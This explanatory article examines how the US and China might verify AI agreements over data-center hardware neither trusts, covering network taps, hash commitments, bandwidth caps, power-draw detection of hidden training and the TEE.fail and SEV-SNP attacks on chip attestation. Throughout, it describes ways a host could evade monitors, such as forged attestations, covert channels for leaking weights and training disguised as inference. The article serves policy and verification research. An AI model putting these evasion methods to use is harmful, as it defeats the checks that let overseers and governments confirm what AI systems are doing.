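# Can international AI verification run over infrastructure the parties distrust?

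## What must be checked, and who controls the equipment

International AI verification means checking whether a state is keeping to an agreed limit on artificial intelligence without relying on its word. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where seals, inspectors and seismometers let rival governments sign treaties without trusting each other. For AI, most of the evidence would come from data centers, the buildings full of specialised chips where companies build and run their models. The state under inspection or its companies own those buildings and nearly everything in them.

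Suppose the United States and China agree that their large data centers will run only models that have passed an agreed set of safety tests. An American official wants to know whether a data center in Guizhou is complying, and a Chinese official wants to know the same about one in Virginia. Neither can find out by visiting, because racks serving an approved model look just like racks serving a forbidden one. Neither can ask for a copy of everything the machines are doing, because that would include the other side's business secrets and its customers' private data. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds monitoring tools, lists claims that a monitor might want to check. One is nearly the same as the claim in this example, that the model running on certain machines is a specific one that has passed certain tests. Others are that machines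 only run finished models and never build new ones, and that the building of a new model follows agreed code and data. Amodo thinks such checks are possible, though it has a commercial interest in them.

The *host* is the state whose data centers are being inspected, together with its companies. The *monitor* is the state or international body that checks the host's claims. Technical papers call them the "prover" and the "verifier". Under a two-way agreement, each country is host at home and monitor abroad, which gives both a reason to limit their demands. If the United States wants to install a device in Guizhou, it must expect a Chinese-built device in Virginia.

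*Compute* is processing power, nearly all of it from specialised AI chips. Developers use it for training and inference. *Training* builds a model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, the *weights*, until the model performs well. *Inference* runs the finished model to get outputs, such as an answer or a piece of code. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who copies it has the model without having paid for the training. So even a host that doesn't mean to cheat has good reason to fear that its monitor will copy the weights.

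### What the monitor relies on

To learn anything about the machines in Guizhou or Virginia, a monitor relies on equipment and people that mostly answer to somebody else.

| What the monitor relies on | Who controls it in Virginia | Who controls it in Guizhou |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | American designers; factories mostly in Taiwan | Chinese designers for a growing share; American designers for the rest |
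| Servers | The American company that owns them; assemblers and parts makers in several countries | The Chinese company that owns them; largely Chinese assemblers |
| Building | A company or landlord under American law | A company or state-owned carrier under Chinese law |
| Power | Utilities, sometimes generators on the site | State-owned grid companies |
| Staff | The American operator | The Chinese operator |
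| Cables inside | The American operator | The Chinese operator |
| Cables outside | Private carriers, then whoever owns the international route | State-owned carriers, then whoever owns the international route |

Chips are the only foothold one rival has in the other's data centers, and that foothold is shrinking. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced American chip China could buy under licence. He added that Chinese buyers had placed few orders while their country tried to build its own supply. The same report describes new American limits on chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. In those data centers, the user may be Chinese and the chips American, while a third state controls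 the building, the power and the police.

The monitor can bring its own equipment, but that equipment sits in the host's building, draws the host's power and sends its readings over the host's cables. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft open to engineers' corrections, is the most detailed public design for this situation and makes physical security a precondition for everything else. Its scheme requires continuous surveillance of the outer perimeter, the people who enter the data center, the devices they touch and the wiring of the monitor's devices. Sensors listen for suspicious radio or acoustic signals, and any guards should come from diverse backgrounds. Under the draft's rule on chips, neither side should trust an information-processing device that it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it.

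All this assumes that the monitor has found the data center. Finding it may be the easiest part, since, as an article in War on the Rocks notes, data centers and their power sources are visible physical infrastructure.

### Three demands on the data

The working draft's basic arrangement keeps almost everything inside the building. A *network tap*, a device that copies or fingerprints the traffic on a data link, sits on the cables between the servers. It turns the traffic into *hashes*, short fingerprints that change if the data change but do not reveal the data. The monitor receives only the hashes, and the host keeps the full records. Each hash is a *commitment*, meaning that once the monitor holds it, the host can no longer substitute a different record. Later the monitor picks some hashes at random and challenges the host to produce the matching records. These go into a sealed set of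 computers on the site, which can *replay* the work by running the recorded computation again to check whether the approved model gives the recorded result. The monitor receives the result of this check in a format both sides agreed on beforehand.

So only a small amount of data travels from Guizhou to Washington: hashes, alarms and verdicts. The data must be unaltered, must not leak the host's secrets, and must keep arriving. A link that the parties distrust threatens each of these requirements in a different way, and a fix for one may not help with another, or may make it worse.

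Alteration is the danger that cryptography handles best. The tap can add a *digital signature*, a mark made with a secret key that anyone can check with a matching public key. If a carrier, a third state or the host changes a single bit on the way, the check fails. Signatures therefore protect almost completely against tampering on a hostile cable, but not against tampering with the device or its input. A host that extracts the device's secret key, or feeds the device traffic from a dummy rack, can produce a false report with a valid signature. *Attestation*, a signed statement by a chip about the software it is running, has a similar weakness. So does the *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a chip meant to keep data and programs safe even from the machine's owner. Both are reliable only if the chip's maker is trustworthy and the chip's keys stay secret.

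With leaks, the host is the one who worries about the monitor. A device that sends hashes out of a building could also send other information, hidden in the timing of its messages or in strings of digits that merely look like hashes. Engineers call a hidden route like this, inside a link or device meant to carry something else, a *covert channel*. How much a thief could take depends on the channel's capacity. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a trillion bytes. Getting it out would take about 32 years at a thousand bytes a second, but less than twelve days at a million. A page describing a new training method would escape in seconds at either speed. Encrypting the link protects against eavesdroppers, but it makes the host's position worse if only the monitor holds the key, because the host can no longer read what is leaving its building. One solution may be the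 *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. The working draft keeps it in reserve until the technique matures.

Cryptography cannot force a cable owner to carry a message. The grid company, the carrier, the guard at the door and any state on the route can each stop the data, and a ship's anchor can cut an undersea cable. According to the working draft, a host that switched off the monitor's hardware would be noticed, because the monitor would see that the commitments had stopped. To cheat undetected, the host has to silence the device and forge plausible output in its place. A cut cable does less damage than a disabled tap, because if the tap keeps signing and storing hashes, the monitor can collect them later. Extra routes make a loss of contact less likely, but each one is another exit for the host to watch.

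### The adversary who does not want to be caught

A monitor facing a state's intelligence services cannot expect perfect security on any of these counts, and the working draft does not ask for it. It relies on a narrower assumption about the opponent. A *covert adversary* is a party that will cheat only if it expects to escape notice. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell analysed this kind of opponent in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, and the draft carries the idea over to states. The host refrains from cheating when

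*p* × *C* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of being caught and *G* the expected gain from cheating. If exposure would cost five times what the cheating could win, a detection chance of just over 20 percent is enough.

Random sampling can raise *p* far above that with little effort. Suppose the monitor examines one record in every thousand, chosen at random after the host has committed to all of them. If the host hides *n* forbidden computations, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 10 percent for a hundred forbidden computations, about 63 percent for a thousand, and more than 99 percent for five thousand. Small-scale cheating will therefore often go undetected. The draft accepts this because its aim is for any evasion to be either very likely to be detected or too small to matter.

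The assumption also changes the balance between attack and defence. An open enemy can keep attacking and lose nothing by failing, while a covert one has to succeed at every attempt. The draft concedes that a covert attacker can build a replica of the monitoring system, practise in secret, and use only the attacks that worked. Even then, it has to get past every layer of the real system at the same time.

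The arithmetic has two weaknesses. First, it covers only computations that enter the record, so a room of chips with no tap on its cables contributes nothing to *p*, and guards, sensors and outside intelligence have to find it. Second, nobody has good numbers for *C* and *G*. The draft asks its readers what scale of secret training or inference would be consequential, and without an answer nobody can say how high *p* needs to be. Whether exposure would deter a great power, and how a monitor can tell cheating from a fault, are also open to dispute.

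The draft assumes the worst case on both sides. The host is a government colluding with all its domestic companies, and the monitor is the same kind of alliance, trying to steal the host's weights, code and training data. Both have the best offensive cyber capabilities in the world. The hardest violation the draft plans for is an approved model being used for a forbidden task, such as a secret influence campaign. A list of approved models would not catch this in the Guizhou case. The draft argues that a system that could catch it would also catch unapproved models and secret training.

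Governments certainly have the means to make companies collude. Chinese law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model after officials judged its capabilities. But a government that can direct a company may not be able to keep thousands of its engineers quiet, and Amodo expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to back up the technical checks. Total collusion is best treated as a design standard. A system that survives it will also survive milder conditions, but designing for it rules out shortcuts such as accepting a chip company's word.

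### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Nolan's article is about *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that AI company employees published on July 28, 2026. Its signatories (1,324, according to Willison, 2026) included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Experts told Nolan that the companies wanted outside help because none can credibly slow down alone, so each needs a way to confirm that the others are slowing too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) had already gone further and drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt dangerous advances in AI, with verification at its center because the parties do not trust each other. Neither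 government welcomed the idea. On September 14 President Trump wrote that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail the country needed, and China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

Ten days later Xi Jinping was in Washington. He and Trump had agreed in May to hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), after a gap in official dialogue that Xiao dates back to May 2024 (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). The September summit set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two official texts match closely, though the American one says "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the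 White House science adviser, added that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen on November 19 Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and the short Chinese record gives little more detail (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

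At the start of December 2026, no agreement was in force that would let the US or China check the other's AI. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practice for now, well short of an arms-control-style deal. A group of Chinese and Western researchers is preparing for something more ambitious. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on November 24, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They consider some of the mechanisms more mature than others, and they expect that finding arrangements both governments could accept will take more research and testing, as well as the involvement of public authorities and industry.

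## Choosing a rule that can be checked

Some limits on AI are far easier to check than others. A monitor can confirm that a rack of chips has no power without learning anything about the software on it. Confirming that a company trained a model the way it promised requires evidence about the company's code, data and weights, which the host most wants to hide. So the choice of rule largely determines how much distrusted equipment the monitor has to rely on.

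| Rule | Evidence that must leave the site | Secrets at risk | Equipment the monitor must believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips switched off or sealed | Power readings, camera images, the state of the seals | How many chips the host has, and where | Its own seals, cameras and meters |
| Cap on compute | Chip counts and hours of use, added up over all sites | Size and timing of the host's projects | Whatever counts the chips and logs their use |
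| Inference only | Alarms from network equipment or power sensors | How busy the chips are; more if the sensors are very fast | Switches and cables, or power probes |
| Only approved models | Hashes of the weights in use, and a verdict that the outputs came from them | Weights and customers' data, if the check leaks | Chips that report honestly, or network taps and a replay computer |
| Training follows a declared plan | Hashes of the training records, and verdicts on samples | Code, data, weights and methods, if the check leaks | Whatever makes the records, and a replay computer |

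Only the first rule, keeping data centers unplugged, lets a monitor work almost entirely with its own instruments. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that governments could have a way to verify this ready in under a year. The monitor would measure the building's power draw, check for on-site generators and perhaps take thermal images. Inspectors would still have to examine the chips before sealing them, because the host could otherwise substitute dummies. The rule is also expensive, because idle chips earn nothing. It suits an emergency, or surplus chips that both sides agree to leave unused.

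A cap on compute lets chips keep running but limits how much computation may go into one model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require registration of every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated a developer who avoids registration by splitting a run across small sites linked by ordinary internet connections. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a run of 10²⁴ operations, about $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶. The model from the largest run would be no better than one trained in the normal way with about a fifth of the computation. A strict cap is therefore much cheaper to evade this way than a loose one.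 Rahman's remedies include chip tracking, whistleblowers and a registration threshold for memory as well as speed, since small sites struggle to hold large models.

These are extrapolations from published experiments, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) leaves open whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. Even if nobody cheats, a cap becomes less effective over time because algorithms improve, so the same amount of compute trains a better model each year. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that a finished model can gain new abilities by using more computation on each answer, with no new training run to declare.

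### Limits on the bandwidth between chips

Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which have to exchange corrections to the weights every few seconds. Inference needs much less traffic, because a group of chips that holds a copy of the model takes in a question and sends out an answer, both short pieces of text. A monitor can use this difference by capping the data rate between small groups of chips, called pods. Chips inside a pod communicate at full speed, so the pod can answer questions efficiently, but it can't usefully join other pods in a large training run.

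Scher and Thiergart worked out an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained in pods of 128 H100 chips. Every 6.2 seconds, each pod had to send out a correction for every weight and receive the combined corrections. At two bytes per correction, that is about 810 billion bytes each way, or 131 billion bytes a second. This rate is 1.5 million times that of the text going into a busy inference pod, which is about 85,000 bytes a second even without compression.

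That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because a cheating developer could exchange corrections less often and compress them. Scher and Thiergart allowed for a hundredfold reduction from each, which lowers the training requirement to about 13 million bytes a second. They suggested a limit of 125,000 bytes a second, which is somewhat more than inference needs and about a hundredth of what training would still need after those reductions. Their allowance has held up well so far. Rahman estimates that low-communication methods need less than 100 megabits (12.5 million bytes) a second, and cites a model with 72 billion weights whose developers compressed the corrections 146-fold with almost no loss of quality.

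At the limit of 125,000 bytes a second, a pod would take 75 days to load the Llama weights, so the monitor has to lift the limit from time to time, perhaps every 48 hours. A host could use those openings to exchange corrections, but it would gain little. Two days is about 28,000 of Llama's training steps, and the main experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite left at most 500 steps between exchanges.

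Training inside a single pod is harder to deal with because the limit doesn't apply to it. An H100 does very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 128 of them would pass the draft agreement's threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about seven and a half months. Smaller pods would take longer, but they might not have enough memory to hold the model. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 trillion bytes of fast memory in total, barely enough for a trillion weights at one byte each.

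Scher and Thiergart think that existing technology would be enough with small changes, and that inspectors could check the limit by looking at cables and switches, without seeing any code. They would put each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case the host has hidden a transmitter. The limit might also stop a data center from generating images and video, which take far more data than text. Developers may come to use most of their training compute to generate text for the model to learn from, in which case most of the work of training would look like inference and pass under the limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds unsolved practical questions, such as how to replace a broken chip in a fixed pod, or how to change a limit after installation without creating a way around it.

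Chips that could only do inference would avoid much of this. Some companies already sell chips that specialise in it, but MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 digest of Scher and Thiergart's report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published it, warns that a determined state might manage to train on them anyway. (MIRI believes that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone if development continues as it is, and it wants an international halt.)

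### Telling training from inference by power draw

A monitor could also measure electricity use instead of monitoring the network. In inference, data go through the model once, in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, and an update that applies the changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

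Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried this with readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained a program to tell training from everything else, which it did with 98.2 percent accuracy. Over five rounds they tried to fool the program by slowing chips down, mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and retrained it after each round. The hardest opponent was an attacker who had studied the program's inner workings. When that attacker used a trick new to the program, it caught 43 to 87 percent of the training. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several chips, which is encouraging because any large run needs many chips.

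The program also raised a false alarm on 3 percent of its readings of other work. In a data center with 100,000 chips that do nothing but inference, about 3,000 chips would be falsely flagged at any moment. A monitor could wait for repeated alarms from the same chips, but that would make it easier for a host to hide training done in short bursts.

A more basic problem with these readings is that the host's own software reports them. The host could invent readings or replay old ones from innocent work. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the chip protects its readings, signs them and confirms that nobody has altered the monitoring program. An American monitor in Guizhou would have no grounds to assume any of that.

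In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) took their own readings instead of using the host's. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a short dip in power during the weight update.

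Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested the program on each disguise after showing it examples of the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises. The fourth, which trains only a small add-on to the model and hides those steps among ordinary inference, escaped detection 12 to 52 percent of the time. Adding a rule that looks for the dip raised detection to at least 98 percent. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so a cheat would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart had feared that a state could pass training off as inference by running it 20 percent slower. The measured slowdowns are larger, but a government that owns its data centers might still accept them.

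These results come from tests on a single chip, with models of at most 21 billion weights and no state engineers trying to evade detection. The monitor would also have to get its probe inside the host's servers and keep it secure there. The host has reason to object, because researchers have used similar measurements to recover a model's design and even its weights. A probe that samples less often might ease this concern, since Gargiulo and Kulp found that detection hardly suffered when they kept only one sample in 256.

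### Identifying a model by its weights

Power draw can't show whether the data center in Guizhou is running only approved models. To check that, the monitor has to know which model is running, and the simplest identifier is a hash of the weights. After the tests, the testers hash the file and add the result to an agreed list. Later, a device in the data center hashes whatever weights the servers load and checks the result against the list. All the host gives away is that a monitor that already has the same file can recognise a copy.

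The weakness is that any change to the weights produces a new hash, even if the model behaves almost exactly like the one that passed the tests. Companies adjust their models constantly and often store the weights in a more compact form to save memory, so either the list of approved hashes grows quickly or the monitor has to hold up routine updates. A host can also leave the approved weights alone and load a small add-on beside them that changes the model's behaviour. The hash of the main file would still match, so the device has to hash everything the servers load.

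A matching hash also doesn't prove that the file is in use. The host could show the approved file to the device and use another to serve customers. MIRI suggests running both the tests and the everyday service inside trusted execution environments, so that the chips can attest that both use the same weights. That would also catch a host that submits a weaker model for testing, but only if the chips can withstand a state's attacks. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a given model produced a given output, but MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* reports that such proofs slow inference by several orders of magnitude. For now the practical alternative is to tap the traffic, commit to it and replay samples.

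### Keeping training records

Checking a promise to follow a declared training plan takes the most evidence. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, proposes one method. The data center keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings, the random seed and copies of the weights saved along the way. An auditor can then pick a stretch between two saved copies, repeat that part of the training and see whether it ends at the recorded weights. The auditor repeats only small pieces, so the check needs far less compute than the run.

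Later work made such records part of wider schemes. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors who visit a data center would probably miss a forbidden run unless the chips log their activity. Scher and Thiergart use the records to account for chip-hours. The host verifies as many hours as it can, some by replay and some by showing that bandwidth limits kept the chips out of any large run, and then argues that too few hours remain unverified for a violation.

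How convincing that is depends on the cap. Suppose a data center with 10,000 H100s can account for 90 percent of its chip time. At the rate used above, the missing tenth could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month but would need eight years to reach 10²⁶. The same records could therefore be enough to show that the host complied with a loose cap, but not a strict one.

Even honest records can have gaps. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so they perform more operations than the declared work needs, and a host could hide forbidden work among the extra operations. A complete record shows only what the machines did, and someone still has to judge whether the declared work complies. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which describes a design for capturing all the traffic in and out of a cluster, leaves that judgment to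 others. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also points out that records from monitored chips reveal nothing about secret ones.

A rival who obtained the transcript could reproduce the host's model, so any replay has to take place in a facility that both sides trust.

### What governments could use now

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues examined which agreements could still be checked in bad conditions. They assumed that training across scattered data centers will lose almost no efficiency and that algorithms may improve rapidly. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which treaties may have to cover.

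Even so, they conclude that governments could verify many agreements today, such as a promise to pool resources for a shared project. They think rules about what data centers compute can't be verified yet, but could be after about five years of serious effort. One way would be to install special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and build a shared data center that both sides have verified. They expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to be hard to verify even then, because the devices move around and armies won't open them up for inspection.

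Scher and Thiergart, who studied rules on training and testing in more detail, came to a similar view. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, so the agreement counts for a little less. They think most of the methods need years of research, but that verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, because physical access can replace missing technology. If chips can't report their own location, inspectors can count them and put up cameras. If chips can't prove what they are running, inspectors can read the code. An inspector could also read the code once, record the power draw of an approved job, and afterwards check only that the power draw still matches. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site and have little contact with their own country, to keep them from taking secrets home. They note that the field moves fast, so the secrets may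 be out of date within months or a couple of years.

It is hard to imagine Washington letting Chinese engineers move into a data center in Virginia to read an American company's code, or Beijing allowing the reverse.

### When a check reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why governments tend to refuse this kind of access. They model a bargain between a state that might arm in secret and a rival that monitors it. If the rival relies only on its own intelligence, a deal can hold when

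[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*W* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds, and τ is the chance that the monitor notices an attempt that fails. *S* is the largest reward the monitor can offer for compliance and withdraw if it discovers cheating. *W* is the advantage of being newly armed, and *k* is the cost of trying. The formula, which leaves out a discount on later gains, resembles the condition for deterring a covert adversary.

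Inspections help by raising τ. But inspectors also learn things useful in a war, such as where to strike, and if they learn enough, the monitoring state may do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. Sometimes no level of inspection is both thorough enough for one side and safe enough for the other. Coe and Vaynman argue that this happened in Iraq after the Gulf War. In their account, Saddam Hussein's government had nothing to hide but blocked the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use what inspectors saw to overthrow it.

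Their main example of success is the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, but concluded they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They instead proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. The negotiators signed the treaty knowing that some violations could go undetected.

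Daley applies the argument to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. A big data center is as easy to see as a missile silo, but it may do civilian and military work side by side, much as a fermenter can make either beer or biological weapons. While checking the size of one run, a monitor could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips. Better analysis might increase the risk of such leaks, because software that finds forbidden runs in monitoring data can also infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking reports. A host that fears this shares less data, which makes the monitor more doubtful and leads it to ask for more access. Daley proposes "filterability", which means that the host can verify for itself what a monitoring channel collected, kept and passed on, but concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against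 a state.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful. A human inspector sees and remembers more than the job requires, but both sides can read every byte of a computer program and confirm that it releases only its result, so neither the host's data nor the monitor's tests reach the other side. Harack points to a trial in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected shared code and ran it on private data from more than one of them. The trial relied on the protected areas of current AI chips, though, and Harack doubts that these would withstand a determined great power. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative likewise considers such checks possible today for low-sensitivity work on a limited scale, and expects the most sensitive work to need heavy investment first.

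Harack's approach has a precedent in the missile sensor, which shows that a narrow check can rescue a negotiation. It also addresses the host's worst fear, model theft, because a thousand yes-or-no verdicts a day come to 125 bytes, and nobody could steal a model at that rate. Daley's worry about schedules remains, because the number and timing of the checks could still show when a laboratory was busy.

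Coe and Vaynman considered a similar solution, a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. This would remove the trade-off in principle, but both sides would have to believe that the third party is impartial and that the rival has not infiltrated it, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. A sealed computer has the same weakness, because both governments would have to trust whoever made its chips.

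## Deciding whose hardware to believe

Even a sealed computer that releases only verdicts depends on whoever made its chips, as does every network tap, sensor and signing device that a monitor might want in Guizhou or Virginia. The monitor fears that such a device will report compliance while the host cheats, and the host fears that it will collect secrets and pass them to the monitor.

Arms controllers call the two assurances *authentication* and *certification*. In authentication, the monitor gains enough confidence that the device's readings reflect the true state of whatever it measures. In certification, the host confirms that the device reveals nothing secret. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, point out that either is fairly easy alone. Doing both is harder because each side wants to be the last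 to examine the device in private, since whoever goes last could alter it after the other has finished.

*Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) adds that authentication covers the data, which must come from the agreed device at the agreed time and reach the monitor unaltered. Digital signatures provide much of this assurance if the device itself is sound.

Testing a device won't show that it is trustworthy. In *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (2001), Kouzes and Fuller, whose laboratory led American work on authenticating instruments for a Russian plutonium store, warn about the "hidden switch", a secret feature that makes a device give a false result on cue. Suppose a network tap computes correct hashes until a particular 16-byte string passes through it. Testers trying a billion strings a second would not expect to find that string even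 in a period as long as the age of the universe.

An agreement between Washington and Beijing has to work even if one of them means to cheat. MacArthur and colleagues assume instead that both governments want their treaty to succeed. They find this somewhat reassuring because either side can veto a design, and a host that abuses its position will be the monitor on the next visit. The options differ in what each side would have to trust without checking.

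| Choice | What the monitor has to believe | What the host has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| The chip maker's own protections | That the maker is honest and the host can't break the chip | That the maker left no way in for the monitor |
| A chip that both sides design | That the review, the factory and the casing are sound | The same |
| Old, simple electronics | Its own inspection | Its own inspection |
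| Random selection from identical units | That taking units apart exposes any change | Its own examination of every unit before the choice |
| Separate devices that must agree | Its own device | Its own device |

### The chip maker's own protections

Trusted execution environments and attestation are the quickest option because many servers already have them. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), their appeal is that a check inside the chip has direct access to the code and data, which every other method has to infer from outside. The same report calls the security problems severe and unsolved. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and the monitor may distrust the company that designed the chip.

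The protections also depend on a kind of trust that suits ordinary business. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, shields a customer's programs and data from the cloud company that runs the machine. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), the customer must still trust AMD to have built the chip honestly, kept its keys safe and written firmware (the chip's built-in software) without exploitable flaws. The customer must also trust whoever houses the machine not to attack it physically. In most clouds one company both houses the machines and runs their software, so the customer has to trust that company not to tamper with the hardware, even though SEV-SNP guards against the software it runs.

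That may satisfy a bank renting servers, but it can't satisfy a monitor in Guizhou, because the host keeps the machine in its own building for as long as it likes, employs the engineers and controls who enters. The host can also practise tampering on identical machines elsewhere.

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a small security company showed in *TEE.fail* that such an attack is possible with less than $1,000 of parts, many of them second-hand. An earlier estimate for this kind of equipment was about $170,000. They installed a device between the processor and the memory of current Intel and AMD servers. On Intel machines with every security update in place, they extracted the keys behind attestation, which let them sign any statement they liked. They also recovered a secret key from a program protected by AMD's newest server processors. Nvidia's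 protections for AI chips depend on those of the processor beside them, and the researchers were able to run AI work unprotected while passing Nvidia's checks. A host could use the same weakness to certify that an approved model was running in a protected area while running something else.

SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* notes that two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory. According to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*, the researchers warned Intel in April 2025, Nvidia in June and AMD in August, and all three acknowledged the problem. Intel's customer notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that its protections do not cover physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*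 (2025) takes the same position and says that AMD plans no fix. Intel has also indicated that no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory.

A software-only attack on AMD's "Milan" server processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, became public in May 2026. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026), both of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, extracted the root secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. An attacker needs full control of the machine's software and the ability to replace its firmware, both of which a data center's owner already has. Anyone who holds the secret can forge an attestation for any firmware version. AMD had designed the keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not help anyone imitate new firmware.

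AMD's bulletin on the first step of the attack, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, describes an old problem that a 2021 update had addressed. AMD told Shen and Qin that it saw no need to act on the second step, because the attack depended on the first. That is reasonable for customers whose cloud company installs AMD's updates, but a host under inspection can put the old firmware back, extract the secret and then present forged proof that the machine is up to date.

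A Chinese state institute broke the attestation of an American chip, told the maker and published the result. An intelligence service that found a similar flaw would have kept it secret.

In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) thinks waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now, and proposes certificates showing which organisation holds each machine. A customer could then reject attestations from machines in unknown hands. Chuang and colleagues describe similar measures. These help when a trustworthy organisation holds the machine and the attacker can't get near it. Under an AI agreement, the certificate would come from the organisation being inspected, because that organisation holds the machine.

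### The H20 dispute

The host has its own reasons to distrust a chip maker, especially a foreign one. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. A backdoor is a hidden way in for someone other than the owner. The regulator cited calls in Congress for exported chips to report their location, and claimed that American experts had said tracking and remote shutdown were ready for use. It published no evidence that the H20 could do either. Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that nobody should build in a backdoor or a kill switch, because hackers would find it.

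In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before export. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, had described the problem such proposals address: once a chip has left the United States, neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department can reliably tell who has it.

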